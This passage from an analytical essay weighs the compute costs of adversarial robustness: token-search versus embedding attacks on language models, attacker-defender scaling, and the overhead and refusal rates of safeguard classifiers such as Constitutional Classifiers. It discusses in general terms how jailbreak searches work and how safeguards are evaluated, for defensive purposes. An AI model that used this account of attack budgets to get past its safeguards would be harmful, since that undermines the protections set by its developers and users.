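Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They may overstate the computation needed for robust training, which they put at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training, citing Mądry and colleagues. Training with the seven-step attack in that work takes only about eight times as much computation. But their conclusion does not depend on this figure, because the first formula leaves out training costs.

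### Official guidance and recorded attacks

The break-even formula requires an estimate of how often attacks occur, and public records give only a rough idea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used simple image edits instead of optimised perturbations.

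Most robust training covers only small pixel changes, so it does not address such attacks. A company facing them could pay for a robust network and get little protection, so the share of attacks in the formula should include only those the defence can stop.

NIST considers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification promising defences against evasion attacks. It describes adversarial training as computationally demanding, and lists lower accuracy as a limitation of adversarial training and smoothing, and computational complexity as a limitation of formal methods. NIST also describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports, since researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off applies to photographs.

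The guidance does not quantify the compute needed for adversarial training, so readers have to estimate it by counting attack steps and training runs.

### Why text makes adversarial training expensive

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training aims to keep the model's behaviour acceptable when someone words a request to make it misbehave. This training needs difficult inputs, as it does for image models, but finding them takes much more computation for language models.

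PGD can change a pixel value slightly, from 120 to 122 for example, but a token can only be replaced with a different token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a passage of 20 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. An attacker can use the gradient to choose which replacements to try, but its predictions are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The attacker therefore has to run the model on many candidates to find out which work.

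A hypothetical search that tries 100 candidates in each of 100 rounds would take 10,000 forward passes for one training example, not counting the gradients. An ordinary training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, so training against this search would take more than 3,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Any search of this kind multiplies the computation by the number of candidates.

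The alternative is to perturb the embeddings directly. They are continuous, so the program can follow the gradient in small steps, as PGD does with pixels. With ten steps, training takes 11 times the computation of ordinary training, about 1/300 as much as the search in the example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) uses this method to reduce the computation adversarial training requires. Related methods perturb the activations in later layers.

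Perturbing embeddings reduces computation, but the radius of the perturbation is hard to tune. A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. A radius that is too small may not reach any other token, while one that is too large may erase the meaning of the request. A person can check whether a perturbed image still fits its label but cannot read a perturbed embedding, so the trainer has to choose the radius by experiment and test the finished model on real text. The computationally intensive search is then needed only for evaluation.

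Training also needs a weight to balance resisting harmful requests against answering harmless ones, much like β in TRADES, because a model could resist every harmful request by refusing all requests, which would make it useless.

### Model size and the attacker's budget

According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), earlier work by Howe and others indicates that increasing a language model's size alone does not consistently improve its robustness, whereas more computation makes attacks predictably more successful. Image classifiers do become more robust as they grow in the CIFAR-10 scaling laws, but there the classifiers of every size were trained against attacks.

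*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) argues that experiments at a fixed amount of computation support only limited conclusions, because either side could use more. A defender can use a larger model or more adversarial training, and an attacker can run a longer search. The effect of scale depends on how much each side gains from the same increase in computation. If doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to quadruple theirs, defence becomes easier with scale, but if the attacker needs only 10% more, it becomes harder.

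An attack success rate measured at one fixed compute budget can fail to distinguish a model that resists attack from one that only takes longer to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore measures both the success rate and the computation an attacker needs, comparing Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The measured durability of a language model's safeguards depends on the evaluation settings, as robust accuracy does for image classifiers.

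### The overhead of safeguard classifiers

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and add a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. This moves much of the computation from training to inference, as ensembles and randomised smoothing do, but the classifier can be far smaller than the model it protects.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. This figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because 0.38% of 5,000 is exactly 19 conversations.

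With only nineteen cases, the estimate is imprecise. If the refusals are independent, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points, or 2,000 to 5,500 additional refusals per million conversations. Some of the additional refusals may have been correct, since the sample was ordinary traffic and could include harmful requests. The conversations came from users of the Free and Pro plans, and the rate may be different for other users, such as a company that does biological research.

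The classifiers' overhead of 23.7% is small next to that of an ensemble of two equal models, which adds 100%. Over time, however, the classifiers can use more computation than adversarial training. A ten-step attack on one training token adds about as much computation as 30 forward passes, while the classifiers add 0.237 of a pass for each token the model processes in use. The two totals are equal once the model has processed about 127 tokens for every token of adversarial training. A popular service would pass that point quickly if adversarial training covered only a short final phase of training.

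To reduce the overhead, Anthropic built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and made several changes to reduce false alarms.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor and compares four designs. The first is the earlier pair of classifiers, one for the input and one for the output. The second is a single classifier that judges the whole exchange, and the third runs two classifiers in sequence. The fourth, intended for production, starts with a linear probe, which multiplies the language model's activations by a fixed set of weights. Its second stage combines a probe with a separate exchange classifier. The paper reports that this fourth design was the most robust and used the least computation, with acceptable refusal rates.

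The arithmetic of a two-stage system explains how it can save so much. If the first stage costs a, the second costs b, and a share f of exchanges reaches the second stage, the average cost is

a + f · b

A linear probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so its overhead a is close to zero. If the second stage used as much compute as the 2025 classifiers and checked 5% of exchanges, the average overhead would fall from 23.7% to about 1.2%. The share f of exchanges sent to the second stage depends on the first stage's threshold, which is one more setting to tune. A low threshold sends more harmless exchanges to the second stage and increases the overhead, while a high one lets more harmful exchanges skip the second stage.

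### What the developers' own figures can show

Both papers evaluate systems that their own authors built. This is hard to avoid for refusals and overhead, because only the company can measure them on its own traffic. The successor paper reports refusal rates from the first week after each system went into production, which is more realistic than a test on stored conversations. Deployment is also good evidence that the company found the overhead acceptable.

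The robustness figures deserve more caution. The successor paper counts the serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries, and includes only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A different cut-off or more skilled testers would change the result. Outsiders cannot repeat this test on the same terms, whereas anyone can download a RobustBench model and attack it again. The figures can help compare Anthropic's own systems with each other, but not rank them against another company's.

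They also may not apply to smaller companies. A developer that already has a small, capable language model can turn it into a classifier, but most of the organisations in the surveys would have to buy a finished product. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared such products from Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and Enkrypt AI, where the researchers work. It found that stronger security often made a system less useful. Enkrypt AI has an interest in how its own product ranks, but less reason to invent a drawback that applies to the whole market.
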